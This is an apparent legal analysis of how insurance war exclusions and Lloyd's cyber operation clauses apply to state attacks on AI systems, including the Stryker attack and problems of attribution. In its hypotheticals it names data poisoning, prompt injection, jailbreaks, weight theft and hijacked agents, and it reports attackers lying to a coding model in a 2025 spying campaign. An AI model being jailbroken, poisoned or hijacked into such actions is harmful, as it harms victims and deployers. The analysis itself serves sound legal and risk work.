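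In the English case *Spinneys (1948) Ltd v Royal Insurance Co Ltd* (1980), Mr Justice Mustill gave the words of a war exclusion their ordinary business meaning, which need not match their meaning in international law. He asked whether the conflict had opposing sides, what they wanted and how they pursued it, and how large its effects were. By those tests, an isolated act of sabotage by one government against another country's companies would be unlikely to count as war. But Merck's clause also mentions hostile action in peacetime, and English law is less settled on that. A passage that i-law reproduces from an older English case defines "hostilities" as hostile acts by agents of governments or of organised rebels, as opposed to private individuals. An insurer that could prove a government's role would rely on that definition, because it depends on who acted and does not mention the method.

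### Three attacks on AI systems

The answers below are drawn by analogy from these disputes. They assume the policy would otherwise cover the loss and the insurer can prove a government was involved.

**A state poisons a commercial model in peacetime.** Suppose an intelligence agency plants false records in public data that a developer uses to train a model for managing cold storage. A year later the model lets a food distributor's freezers warm up, and $8 million of stock spoils. Under the New Jersey test the exclusion would not apply, even if the agency admitted planting the records. The distributor's position is much like Merck's, because in both cases the attacker corrupted a commercial supplier's product and harmed ordinary customers.

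The answer might change if the agency had a military plan, for example if it chose this developer because an army uses the same model in storing its rations, and set the fault to appear on the day of an invasion. The agency would still have planted the records in peacetime, but the clause applies in both peace and war, and the attack would now have a military objective. A distributor that supplies only supermarkets would argue that its loss was a side effect, and the insurer would reply that the fire at the milk plant was a side effect too.

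If an exclusion refers only to "warlike action by a military force", the insurer must show more than a hostile act by a civilian agency. The standard clause, however, also includes governments that use "military personnel or other agents".

**A state disables a hospital's AI during a war.** Suppose a hospital in a country at war uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients to treat first. The enemy's armed forces disable the system an hour before a missile strike so that the hospital cannot cope with the casualties. A New Jersey court would probably apply the exclusion because the cyber-attack, like the flare, is part of a military operation, even though the hospital is a civilian institution. The victims' civilian status does not help the hospital either. New York courts applied a war exclusion to the death of a civilian passenger on the *Lusitania*, the liner that a German submarine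 sank in 1915.

If the same government's hackers attack the hospital in the same week only to collect a ransom, the hospital has a much better case for coverage, because the war is only the background, as it was for the ships in the convoy. The exclusion should also fail if the attackers are volunteers who sympathise with the enemy but do not act for its government. This distinction is likely to matter, as Simmons & Simmons describe a surge in attacks by politically motivated hackers during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East.

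The policy's wording on causes and exceptions could also change the result. Merck's exclusion applied regardless of any other cause that contributed to the loss, so under that wording the hospital would gain nothing by showing that its backup system had also failed. In California, however, the Ninth Circuit explained that an excluded risk defeats a claim only if it was the predominant cause. If the hospital is claiming on a cyber policy, the war exclusion may have an exception for "cyberterrorism". The law firm K&L Gates, in *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023), says that some policies define this broadly enough to include attacks intended to cause harm for political objectives. The hospital might have to prove that the exception applies, although the insurer would have to prove the exclusion.

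Strikes on data centers caused outages during the 2026 conflict. A physical attack like these would be simpler in one respect, because if a missile destroyed the data center that ran the hospital's model, nobody would dispute that there had been military action. A hospital in a neutral country could still argue that its lost income was not a direct enough result of the strike, but the drifting flare case would be a difficult precedent for it.

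**A state attacks a model used by armed forces.** Suppose a developer supplies the same model to several thousand companies and to an army, which uses it to plan supply routes. In peacetime, a foreign military unit corrupts the model to slow the army down, and the developer claims the cost of restoring it. The insurer has a much stronger case than Merck's insurers had, because the attackers had a military target and a military objective. The developer's best reply is the stricter version of the New Jersey test, under which a military objective alone does not make a computer intrusion military action.

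What the unit did to the model would also matter. *Universal Cable* describes warlike action as the kind of operation that countries at war resort to, carried out by a government's military forces. Sabotaging an army's planning software might fit that description, but copying the model to study it probably would not, because governments constantly spy on one another in peacetime.

The companies that use the same model could also have losses, and their coverage may depend on how the developer runs it. If the army has its own copy on separate servers and the attackers corrupt only the companies' copy, they have attacked a civilian product, and *Merck* favors the insured. If everyone shares one copy, the companies' losses follow from an attack on a military target, and thousands of companies may claim at once. The insurers would again cite the milk plant. The companies would reply that they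 bought an ordinary business tool and that the army was one of thousands of customers. None of the older cases involved a product with both military and civilian customers.

Injured soldiers might also sue the developer if the country later goes to war and the corrupted model sends a convoy down the wrong road. The developer's liability insurer would then cite *Diamond Shamrock*. The exclusion in that case covered liability resulting "directly or indirectly" from war, so an accident on a peacetime exercise would probably fall outside it. The developer could also argue that Agent Orange had one foreseeable use, while its model also drafts letters and plans grocery deliveries. The insurer would want to see the contract, because that argument would be weaker if the developer had adapted the model to the army's specifications.

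## Testing the exclusions for state-backed cyber operations

In August 2022, before the courts had finished with the NotPetya cases, Lloyd's of London issued Market Bulletin Y5381. Lloyd's is a marketplace in which groups of investors, called syndicates, sell insurance under central rules. The bulletin told syndicates to exclude certain state-backed attacks from their standalone cyber policies starting 31 March 2023. A company claiming on such a policy for an attack on its AI system therefore faces different questions from those Merck faced. Whether the attack was military matters less than whether a state carried it out and, under most of the new clauses, how badly it harmed a country.

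The American law firm Jenner & Block, in *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents*, lists the bulletin's five requirements. The policy wording must:

- exclude losses from war, declared or not, if the policy has no separate war exclusion;
- exclude losses from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities;
- make clear whether the policy covers computer systems outside the impaired state;
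- set out a robust basis on which the parties will agree which state was responsible;
- define all its key terms clearly.

These are minimum requirements, and insurers and brokers responded with dozens of different clauses. In May 2024 Lloyd's sorted them into seven types in a second bulletin, Y5433, *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Lloyd's, 2024). The table shows which losses each of the first five types excludes.

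| Type | State attacks that are part of a war | Peacetime state attacks that significantly impair a state | Losses from those peacetime attacks outside the impaired state | Lesser peacetime state attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Only inside the warring states | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes, but judged by whether states respond with force and by broad damage to infrastructure | Varies | No |

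Type 6 was for clauses that Lloyd's tolerated temporarily, and Type 7 was for non-compliant clauses or no clause. Lloyd's barred Type 7 from July 2024 and Type 4 from January 2025. A syndicate that wants to cover cyber-attacks in a conventional war must now do so through a separate, explicit grant of cover. One example is the product for American infrastructure operators described in Recamara (2026), *Antares backs new affirmative cyber war cover for US critical infrastructure operators*.

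### The model clauses

Most of the market uses four model clauses, or adaptations of them, written by the Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body for the insurers at Lloyd's. The clauses are numbered LMA5564 to LMA5567, and the current texts date from January 2023. Each has an A version, with a paragraph on attribution, and a B version without one. Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023) named LMA5567, a Type 3 clause, as the most commonly used.

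All four define a cyber operation as the use of a computer system by a state, or by someone it directs or controls, to disrupt a computer system, deny access to it or degrade its functionality, or to "copy, remove, manipulate, deny access to or destroy information in a computer system".

LMA5567A, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023), excludes losses from a war, from a cyber operation that is part of a war or "the immediate preparation for a war", and from a cyber operation that makes a state an "impacted state". A state is impacted if the operation has had "a major detrimental impact" on its security or defence, or on its functioning because of disruption to the "availability, integrity or delivery" of an essential service. The clause defines essential services as those needed to maintain a state's vital functions, such as financial institutions,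 health services and utilities. Under the clause, war requires physical force, so a cyber-attack cannot be a war by itself.

The Type 1 clause, the *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023), excludes any loss arising from any cyber operation, with no impairment threshold. A Type 2 clause, the *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3* (2023), has the threshold but no exception for computers outside the impacted state.

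The other Type 2 clause, the *War Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2* (2023), has two blanks where the parties write the most the insurer will pay for lesser state operations, per operation and per year. If they leave the blanks empty, the policy doesn't cover cyber operations at all, so the Type 2 clause gives the insured only Type 1 cover.

### Which attacks on AI count as cyber operations

The examples below assume the insurer can prove a state's role, which is often hard. The answers come from the wording of the definition.

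An insurer can easily show that an AI system is a "computer system", because the term includes software, cloud infrastructure and data storage, which covers both a model and its reference store. Whether the exclusion applies depends on whether the attack did what the exclusion's verbs describe.

**Poisoning.** If an intelligence agency breaks into a deployer's reference store and alters the records, it has manipulated information in a computer system. The case is less clear if the agency publishes thousands of false web pages and a developer's software collects them for training. The agency never enters the developer's systems, but the definition does not require a break-in, and a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine its behavior) are information in a computer system. If the agency wrote the pages in order to change those numbers, it has arguably used a computer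 to manipulate them. If it wrote them as ordinary propaganda for human readers and the model absorbed them by accident, the insurer's case is much weaker, because the definition covers use of a computer "to" manipulate information, which suggests that the state must have meant to do so.

Whether a prompt injection attack counts as a cyber operation under these exclusions usually depends on what the hijacked agent does. If it forwards a customer list, the attacker has copied information, and if it deletes files, the attacker has destroyed information. A fraudulent payment is a less clear fit, though an insurer could argue that a payment record is also information.

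Suppose a foreign agent with an ordinary account jailbreaks a chatbot and gets it to write a convincing phishing email. He has changed no files, and the chatbot works as before for everyone else. An insurer could argue that he manipulated the model, but that misreads the exclusion. The clause requires a state to manipulate information, and the neighboring verbs all describe things done to information already in the system, not getting a model to write something new. The insurer could argue more plausibly that the safeguards are part of the system's functionality and that he degraded them, but a court that reads exclusions narrowly would probably reject this where the lapse lasted for one conversation. A jailbreak that extracts another customer's records is a cyber operation, because it copies them.

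The insured may get little benefit from winning this point, because a jailbreak may fall outside the policy's trigger for much the same reason.

**Theft of the model.** Copying a model's weights is espionage that may damage nothing, and the developer may not notice it for months. It still counts as a cyber operation under the Lloyd's Market Association's 2023 clauses because their definition includes the word "copy". Under an earlier version, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2*, the state had to "disrupt, deny, degrade, manipulate or destroy information". *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023), from Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, keeps the older list of verbs, so it does not cover a theft that copies the weights and leaves everything running.

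Munich Re's clause also requires the attacked system to be "of or in another sovereign state". It therefore does not apply when a government secretly hacks a developer in its own country, but the association's clause does.

A developer with a Type 1 clause would lose all cover for the theft, including the cost of investigators and lawyers. Under Types 2 and 3, the insurer would also have to show a major detrimental impact on a state. It would have no realistic chance of doing so for a model that answers questions about parcel deliveries. If the model is very good at finding flaws in other people's software, the insurer could argue with some force that a hostile state's possession of it damages national security. But the clause requires that the operation "has had" a major impact, and the developer could reply that this hasn't happened until somebody uses the model.

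Building an imitation of a model from its answers is harder to classify. The imitator copies text that the system gave him and never sees the weights. An insurer would say that he copied information in a computer system, while the developer would say that the system is meant to answer questions.

### When a state uses the model to attack someone else

Suppose state hackers jailbreak a developer's coding model and use it to write malware that shuts down a hospital group's network. The hospitals sue the developer, alleging weak safeguards. The jailbreak may not be a cyber operation, but the attack on the hospitals clearly is.

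The association's clauses exclude "liability" as well as the insured's own losses, and they do not require the operation to target the insured's systems. Under a Type 1 clause, the developer would probably lose cover for its legal costs and any damages, however minor the attack.

The developer's best reply is that the cyber operation was not a close enough cause of its liability for the exclusion to apply. The clauses exclude losses "directly or indirectly arising from" a war, but only losses "arising from" a cyber operation. The developer can argue that omitting "directly or indirectly" means a cyber operation must be a closer cause, and that its liability arises from its own mistakes in building the safeguards. The insurer would answer that the hospitals are suing for the damage the attack did and would have no claim without it. The insurer probably has the stronger argument, although a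 court that favors the insured could rely on the difference in wording.

Under a Type 3 clause, the developer keeps its cover unless the attack made some state an impacted state. If it did, the developer is in a worse position than its customers, because the exception for losses outside the impacted state protects only systems "used by the insured or its third party service providers". If the malware spread to a hospital in a neighboring country, the hospital could still claim on its own Type 3 policy. But if the hospital sued the developer, the developer might have no cover, because the hospital is neither the insured under the developer's policy nor one of the developer's service providers.

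The developer also cannot rely on its technology errors and omissions policy to avoid the problem. Lloyd's applies its rules to combined policies that have a cyber section. Beazley, a large cyber insurer, says in a guide for brokers, *Catastrophic Cyber Risks*, that it uses the same war exclusion in its errors and omissions policies.

### How much damage is enough

Beazley's guide gives the clearest public account of the threshold. It describes a major detrimental impact as one on essential services that leads to severe economic or social consequences or to loss of life, and gives examples of attacks that fell short:

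- The ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021 stopped fuel deliveries to the eastern United States for several days. Drivers bought petrol in a panic, airlines changed their schedules, and the president declared a state of emergency.
- WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of computers around the world, including those of National Health Service hospitals in England and Scotland.
- The SolarWinds breach affected several American government agencies and well-known companies.

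These examples would help an insured a good deal, but they are one insurer's explanation, and the policy wording prevails over them. Beazley's comment on SolarWinds also concerns only essential services. The intruders got into government agencies, and the guide doesn't cover whether the intrusion had a major impact on American security.

By this standard, a state-backed attack that took a popular AI model offline for three days would probably not impair a country, even if thousands of companies lost money. Hospitals would go back to sorting patients by hand, and banks would answer the phone more slowly. An attack on the model's accuracy could be far worse. If most hospitals in a country used one model to check drug doses, a hostile state could poison it so that it approved dangerous ones, and patients could die for six weeks before anyone found the cause. No system would have gone down, but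 the clause also covers disruption to the "integrity" of a service, and this attack would very likely meet the threshold.

The same operation might cause a furniture shop that uses the model for customer emails to send $40,000 in refunds it did not owe. Under a Type 2 or Type 3 clause, a shop in the impacted state loses its cover too, because the exclusion depends on the operation's effect on the country, regardless of the size of the shop's own loss. The shop cannot judge this risk when it buys the policy, because it doesn't know which hospitals, banks or power companies use the same model.

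The Australian law firm Allens, in *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022), complained that undefined terms in the association's earlier clauses would cause disputes, and the 2023 versions still don't define "major". Simmons & Simmons ask how long an impairment must last, and whether the exclusion applies if a state restores its security quickly. It is also unclear whether several small attacks can be counted together under the association's clauses, which refer only to "a cyber operation". Beazley's *War and Cyber War Exclusion* (2023), an American endorsement, applies to a "series of related, repeated or continuing harmful acts", so an insurer could combine a poisoned model in March with an attack on a payment network in May if it could show they were related.

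Some variants raise the threshold. The association's list of approved wordings, *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), notes that several clauses from AIG and one from Zurich do not apply the impairment test when the operation affects only the insured. A clause by the broker Marsh also does not apply the test when the operation affects only one provider of essential services. These variants matter to a company, such as a national payment processor, that could otherwise lose its cover because an attack on it alone could impair a country. They would help an AI developer less, because an attack on its model severe enough to impair a country would almost certainly hurt its customers too.

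### Where the model runs

A Type 3 clause preserves cover for the "direct or indirect effect" of an operation on a system that is "not physically located in an impacted state". The insurer CFC describes similar protection in its own policy as cover for "collateral damage" (*Upgraded war exclusion for cyber FAQs*, 2022). This protection is easy to apply to a factory with its own servers. It is harder to apply to a developer that runs copies of one model in several countries and sends each request to whichever has spare capacity.

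Suppose an Irish retailer takes orders through a model that runs in Virginia and Frankfurt. A state attack corrupts the Virginia copy and harms American hospitals so badly that the United States becomes an impacted state. The retailer's requests were going to Virginia that week, so its online sales stop. The insurer argues that the exception does not apply because the affected system was in Virginia. The retailer replies that its ordering software in Dublin also stopped working, which was at least an "indirect effect" on a computer system in Ireland. The retailer's argument seems stronger, since the clause treats software as a computer system and expressly covers indirect effects.

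An American clinic could try the opposite argument. If it was using the Frankfurt copy and the attack corrupted that copy too, the clinic could say that the affected system was in Germany. Its insurer would reply that the clinic's own computers, which were giving doctors the wrong doses, are in the impacted state. A court might be reluctant to cover a clinic in the impacted state because the data center it used was abroad, but the wording does not rule out the argument.

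Either company would need records of where the developer processed its requests, which deployers seldom have a reason to keep. The insured may have to prove that an exception applies, and a contract that fixes the hosting region would make that much easier.

The exception also doesn't apply to operations that are part of a war. The broker Lockton, in *Cyber insurance*, imagines a company based in a neutral country with offices in a country at war. The enemy's malware enters through those offices and shuts down the company worldwide. Lockton suggests that the insurer may still have to pay for the losses outside the country at war. That is doubtful under LMA5567A if the attack was part of the war, because the exclusion then applies wherever the loss falls. The Type 4 clauses differed from the other types by covering such losses, but Lloyd's has barred them.

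Poisoning also makes it harder to decide whether an operation was part of a war. If a state corrupts a model two years before an invasion and the fault appears on the day the invasion begins, planting the fault would hardly count as "immediate preparation". The insurer would argue that the operation continued until the fault took effect. The Munich Re and Beazley clauses do not mention preparation, so under them the insurer would need that argument even if the state had planted the fault a week before the invasion.

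### A test based on how governments respond

Chubb (2022), a large insurer with its own company outside Lloyd's, takes a different approach in its international cyber policy, which the Lloyd's Market Association classes as Type 5. The war exclusion applies when a malicious computer act or unauthorised access by a state or state-sponsored group results in, or "is cited as a reason" for, certain political acts: a government order to use force against a state, United Nations Security Council action to authorise force or economic sanctions, the use of force by NATO or a similar alliance, or a formal declaration of war. The exclusion does not depend on how much harm a country suffers.

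This test gives very different results for AI. A state's theft of a developer's weights would not trigger the war exclusion unless governments reacted in one of these ways. Even the poisoning of the dose checker would not trigger it if the victims' government responded only with criminal charges and public condemnation. But a minor attack on one company would lose its cover if a government cited it among its reasons for an air strike. The test is therefore easy to apply but somewhat arbitrary, because the outcome depends on how politicians respond and how they justify it, perhaps months after the loss.

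Chubb deals with widespread failures mainly through a separate exclusion for outages of infrastructure that outsiders run, whoever caused the outage. Its definition of infrastructure lists electricity, telecommunications, internet infrastructure, satellites and payment platforms, but not AI models. The policy treats outsourced software and data processing as a shared system that it can cover. A deployer is therefore more likely to be covered when its AI supplier goes down than when its electricity supplier does.

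The developer is less well covered, because the policy excludes claims arising from anything the insured develops, sells or licenses to others. If state hackers used its model to attack a hospital, the developer might avoid the war exclusion but still lose its cover under this one.

### Do the clauses go too far?

Lloyd's argued in 2022 that cyber losses could "greatly exceed what the insurance market is able to absorb". According to Hinton (2026), a September 2026 study by the reinsurer Swiss Re's research institute similarly concluded that "extreme cyber accumulation" is by definition beyond the capacity of private companies.

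Lawyers for policyholders think insurers are trying to take back what they lost in court. Anderson Kill's *Insurance Companies Move to Expand Scope of War Exclusions* (2022) accused Lloyd's of trying to broaden the traditional war exclusion. Latham & Watkins, in *War Exclusion Developments in Cyber Insurance Policies* (2023), reported that insurers were asserting the exclusion for incidents outside the United States that had a major detrimental impact on operations inside it. Jenner & Block warned that companies could be left without adequate cover for devastating attacks. But CFC says its own clause narrows the exclusion by defining cyber war and setting a high threshold.

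Both sides are right, but they compare the Lloyd's clauses with different readings of the exclusion in Merck's policies. The New Jersey judges held that it required military action. Every type of Lloyd's clause can exclude a peacetime attack that involves no military action, so the lawyers are correct that the clauses remove cover in peacetime. Merck's insurers argued that the exclusion covered any government act done out of ill will, and a clause with a high threshold excludes far less than that.

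NotPetya shows how much the choice of clause matters. Suppose Merck had claimed on a cyber policy, and the insurer proved that Russia was responsible and that the virus had made Ukraine an impacted state. A Type 2 clause would exclude the whole loss, but a Type 3 clause would leave most of it covered, because more than 80 per cent arose in the United States. If the insurer could also show that the attack was part of the armed conflict in Ukraine, the "collateral damage" argument that failed in New Jersey would have a good chance of defeating the entire claim, even under a Type 3 clause.

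Lloyd's conceded in its 2024 bulletin that not all state-backed attacks pose a systemic risk, and that systemic risk also comes from other sources. It singles out states because they may intend to disrupt other countries, and so may design their attacks to cause systemic failure. That reason justifies a clause with a threshold, but not Type 1, which Lloyd's still permits and which excludes even the theft of a single company's model.

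None of the cyber-operation clauses would apply if a criminal gang caused the same damage. Beazley partly addresses this by capping payments regardless of who is responsible. For customers with revenues under 100 million dollars, euros or pounds, it halves the limit for their own losses if one of four named cloud providers is down for more than 72 hours. The cap would apply if an AI service failed because one of these providers did, but not if the developer's own systems were at fault.

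It is hard to predict how insurers will apply these clauses. Lockton knows of no cyber claim that an insurer has denied under a war exclusion. The Lloyd's Market Association certifies that the clauses on its list meet the Lloyd's requirements, but does not advise on whether any of them will work as an exclusion.

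## Proving that a state was behind the attack

Every exclusion for state-backed cyber operations depends on a state having been behind the attack, which attackers usually try to hide. No court appears to have decided how much evidence an insurer needs to prove it. Merck's insurers had experts who blamed people working for Russia. The New Jersey trial judge ruled against the insurers because of the meaning of the clause, not for lack of attribution, as the law firm Kennedys point out in *What is Hostile or Warlike?* Kennedys, who think the ruling was wrong, also call a lack of attribution a weaker argument than many people contend. That may be true when attackers boast about what they have done, but it is much less convincing when they keep quiet.

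The insurer has to prove who carried out the attack, that they were acting for a state, and that the attack caused the insured's loss. In a civil case, it normally has to show that each is more likely than not.

Identifying the attacker means identifying a person or group. Investigators can trace an intrusion to a rented server in Amsterdam without learning who rented it.

Linking that group to a state is often harder, and the link required depends on the policy's wording. The Lloyd's Market Association's 2021 clauses covered operations "by or on behalf of a state". The 2023 versions require that the state carried out, directed or controlled the operation. Volunteers who support a government and choose their own targets might arguably act on its behalf, but it doesn't direct them. Journalists' labels don't settle whether a state directed an attack. *Iran-linked cyberattack sparks policy debate*,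 an article in the Australian insurance press, calls one attack "state-aligned", which could describe the work of such volunteers or of a group the state directs.

Doubt about who carried out an attack compounds doubt about whether they were acting for a state. Suppose an expert is 70 per cent sure that a certain group carried out an attack, and 70 per cent sure that the group takes orders from a government. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are right is 49 per cent, just short of more likely than not. A security firm's "high confidence" in only one of these judgements is therefore not enough to show that a state was behind the attack.

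The insurer must also show a causal connection between the state's act and the loss, as Allens note. If a state's hackers and a ransom gang were both in a company's network in the same week, the insurer has to show that the state's hackers were the ones who wiped the servers.

### The "A" and "B" clauses

The Lloyd's Market Association's 2023 model clauses come in A and B versions, and only the A version deals with attribution. It requires the insurer and the customer to weigh whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" they have, which can include an official finding by the government of the country where the affected computer is. According to the association's *Cyber War & Cyber Operation Clauses Updated* (2023), an insurer at Lloyd's that wants to use a B clause must show Lloyd's that it has agreed a way of settling attribution with its customers, or explain why it doesn't need one. The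 association's list of approved wordings also marks clauses from Beazley, Mosaic and Marsh, and several from AIG and Zurich, as lacking attribution terms.

The difference between the A and B clauses is smaller than it sounds. The A paragraph leaves the burden of proof on the insurer and makes nobody's opinion binding. It also provides no way to resolve a disagreement over the same evidence, so the two sides would end up in front of a judge or arbitrator, as they would under a B clause. It does help with two lesser arguments, since the insured can't easily object that a government statement is irrelevant and the insurer can't easily insist on waiting for one.

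The original version, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2021), went much further. It made the view of the government where the affected computer was located the "primary but not exclusive" factor in attributing an attack. Until that government gave its view, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible, and "during this period no loss shall be paid". If the government took unreasonably long, stayed silent or said it could not attribute the attack, the insurer had to prove attribution with other evidence.

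For a company with no working computers, an open-ended wait for payment could do more damage than losing the dispute a year later. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons also doubted that an insurer would be qualified to judge whether an inference was reasonable, and another firm, Bradley, pointed out in *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022) that the government making the attribution could itself be the attacker. The Lloyd's Market Association has since said that its 2023 clauses with an impairment threshold were not drafted to exclude peacetime damage that one part of a state does to another. It gave no such assurance for its strictest clause, which has no threshold.

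Munich Re kept the three stages but dropped the sentence about not paying. Its clause relies on the government of the "impacted state", which is circular because a state is impacted only if another state's operation has badly harmed it. So the parties need to know that a state was responsible before they know whose government to ask.

Other insurers name the agencies whose findings count. The broker Mula, in *Iran, Cyber War and Your Policy* (2026), mentions policies that refer to the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security or the intelligence agencies of the G7 countries. This is more predictable, as long as one of those agencies says publicly who was behind the attack.

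### Governments, security firms and paid experts

A government has the best access to evidence about who was behind an attack, including intercepted messages and informants. But it may have political reasons for naming a culprit, it rarely explains its reasoning in full, and an insurer cannot call its spies as witnesses. A security firm publishes more of its work, which other researchers can check, but its evidence comes mainly from its own customers' systems. The parties' own experts can examine the insured's logs and answer questions in court, though each side chooses and pays its own.

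An insurer would want at least two kinds of evidence that a state was behind the attack. A government statement supported by published research and the insured's own logs would be hard to rebut. If the insurer had only a government statement, a judge would have to decide how far to trust an unexplained conclusion.

The law firm Carey Olsen explains in *Reforming the 'War Exclusion' in the context of rising Cyber Warfare* that governments do not publicly attribute most cyber incidents, because they lack conclusive evidence, want to protect intelligence sources or value good relations with the state concerned. A government's silence is therefore weak support for an insured who argues that the government is not convinced, but the insurer still has to prove the state's involvement with other evidence.

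A denial by the accused state proves little. Simmons & Simmons note that Russia denied responsibility for NotPetya and pointed to the damage in its own country. Disagreement between neutral governments would be a bigger problem, and AI makes it more likely. If attackers corrupt a model that runs in both Virginia and Frankfurt, the affected computers are in two countries, and the American government might blame a state while the German government says it cannot tell. The A clause doesn't rank the two governments' views. It gives a government's attribution only as one example of evidence, so either side in a coverage dispute could also cite a third country's.

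### The attack on Stryker

The United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. On 11 March, employees of Stryker, a medical equipment maker, found that someone had wiped their laptops and phones. A group called Handala claimed responsibility. It said it had erased more than 200,000 devices in 79 countries, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens, but teiss' *FBI seizes Handala hacktivist websites following destructive cyberattack on Stryker* puts the number at about 80,000. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) reported that, as of 11 March, neither the company nor any cybersecurity agency had confirmed that an Iranian group was behind the attack.

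On 19 March the US Justice Department announced that it had seized four web domains used by Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. The department said the ministry had used one of them to "claim credit" for a destructive attack that month on an American medical technology company. It did not name the company, but the date and description match the attack on Stryker. It said the FBI had linked the four domains through shared leak sites, Iranian internet addresses and a common way of operating. CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026) reports that the department also described Handala as one of several public personas of a hacking unit within the ministry, and that the group's site was back within a day.

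People in the business disagreed on whether this counted as attribution. SecurityWeek wrote that the department had confirmed the link researchers already suspected between Handala and the ministry. Four days after the announcement, Araullo (2026) still wrote in *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries* that the American government had made no formal determination.

Both descriptions are defensible. The department said that the ministry claimed credit for the attack, which is not quite the same as saying that the ministry carried it out. Its account came from an application to seize websites, which requires only probable cause, a lower standard than an insurer would have to meet, and no one had argued the other side. According to teiss, the seizure notice referred to activity "on behalf of, or in coordination with" a foreign state. Coordination is a looser link than the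 direction or control that the association's clauses require.

An insurer would probably still prove Iran's role, because it would have the attackers' own claim, the department's account and the earlier research, with little evidence pointing elsewhere. Simmons & Simmons treat a group's open allegiance to a state as a useful indicator but not proof.

Stryker's own statements would not help an insurer much. Its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed on 23 March, described a malicious file that hid the intruder's activity and could not spread, but named no attacker. Knobbe Martens noted that the company also thanked the government for seizing domains linked to the "purported threat actors". Such caution is sensible for any company with a claim to make, because an insurer could quote a press release that blamed Iran. It may not matter in Stryker's case, since the company does not appear to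 have had a cyber policy, according to Haynes Boone's *Repko in Healthcare Info Security* (2026).

If Stryker had held a policy with the common Type 3 clause, LMA5567A, the insurer would have struggled to show that the attack had a major detrimental impact on the United States. The attack did have some effect on an essential service. According to The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence*, prosecutors said in court papers that it interfered with emergency care in some Maryland hospitals, where clinicians had to describe patients' conditions over the radio. Some hospitals also disconnected from Stryker as a precaution.

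Stryker's *Form 10-Q* (2026) called the attack's effect on the company material. Higher manufacturing and supply chain costs, mainly from idle factories, cut its gross margin for the quarter by two percentage points, or about $120 million. But sales rose by 2.6 per cent, and by 11 May the company said it was fully operational. If Beazley is right that the Colonial Pipeline shutdown fell short of the threshold, this attack almost certainly did too.

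The insurer has a better argument under another part of the same clause, which excludes operations "carried out as part of a war" and has no impairment test. The physical fighting had started eleven days before the attack. Handala called the attack retaliation. Mula reports that the group cited a missile strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, while the Justice Department quoted its complaint about cyber-attacks on Iran's allies.

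Stryker could reply that revenge on a maker of hospital beds was a response to the war, not part of the fighting. According to Lockton, if a state at war attacks an enemy weapons manufacturer, the insurer may be able to show the link to the war, but an attack on a drinks manufacturer is unlikely to fall within the exclusion. Stryker is somewhere in between, since it has a $450 million Defense Department contract, according to Araullo. The attacker's purpose seems a better test than who the victim's customers are, and on that test the insurer has the stronger case. Under the association's strictest clause, the insurer would have needed to prove only that Iran was responsible.

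Governments can also take months to say who was behind an attack. The eight-day gap between the attack and the announcement was unusually short; the American government did not blame Russia for the June 2017 NotPetya attack until 2018. Simmons & Simmons suggest that insurers could pay for investigators and other early costs while reserving the right to refuse the rest of the claim later.

### An AI developer's records as evidence

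When attackers use a commercial AI model, its developer may hold evidence that nobody else has. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that attackers had used its coding tool in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The company said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

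Anthropic published much more about how the campaign worked than about why it blamed China. It did not release the network addresses or account details that would let an outsider check the link to China. The conclusion may well be right, and companies often withhold such details to avoid helping attackers. But an insurer that offered the report as evidence would have the conclusion without the reasons for it, and a judge might give it little weight unless someone from Anthropic explained those reasons.

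The developer's underlying records could be much more useful. They may include sign-up and payment details, login times, internet addresses and the full text of what the user asked for. An attacker's instructions can reveal his targets and priorities, which malware seldom does. These records would be good evidence of which account took part in an attack, but weaker evidence of who was behind the account, since a careful attacker uses a false name, somebody else's card and a server in another country. He may also lie to the model, as in the 2025 campaign, when the attackers pretended to work for a legitimate security company.

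The right to demand the developer's records depends on whose policy is in dispute. If the developer is the insured, its insurer can usually ask for them under the policy's cooperation clause. If the insured is one of the victims, the developer is not a party to the policy, so that clause does not bind it. In the United States, either side in a lawsuit can seek a subpoena, but federal privacy law limits what communications providers may give private litigants, especially the contents of messages. A developer could argue that this law protects its users' conversations with a model. Police can get more with a warrant but have no duty to share it with an insurer. Developers also delete logs, so a party that wants them should ask early.

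Publishing an attribution could cause customers to lose their cover, though mainly under clauses with no impairment threshold. Suppose a hijacked AI agent steals drawings from a design firm with such a clause, and the insurer has no idea who was responsible. The developer then announces that a foreign intelligence service ran the campaign. Under an A clause, the parties should consider the announcement as evidence, and it may be enough for the insurer to start building a case. A firm with a Type 3 clause faces little risk, because the theft of its drawings did not impair a country.

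The developer may have the same clause in its own policy, which would give it a reason to describe an attack without naming a state. That would be bad for other companies trying to defend themselves, and it might not protect the developer's cover for long, because an insurer that suspected a state was responsible could demand the developer's internal analysis.

### AI-written code and borrowed identities

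Investigators often recognise a group by its habits, such as reused code, spelling mistakes and working hours that fit a time zone. Attackers already fake these clues. King & Wood Mallesons describe "false flags", in which attackers insert code associated with another group or work during another country's office hours.

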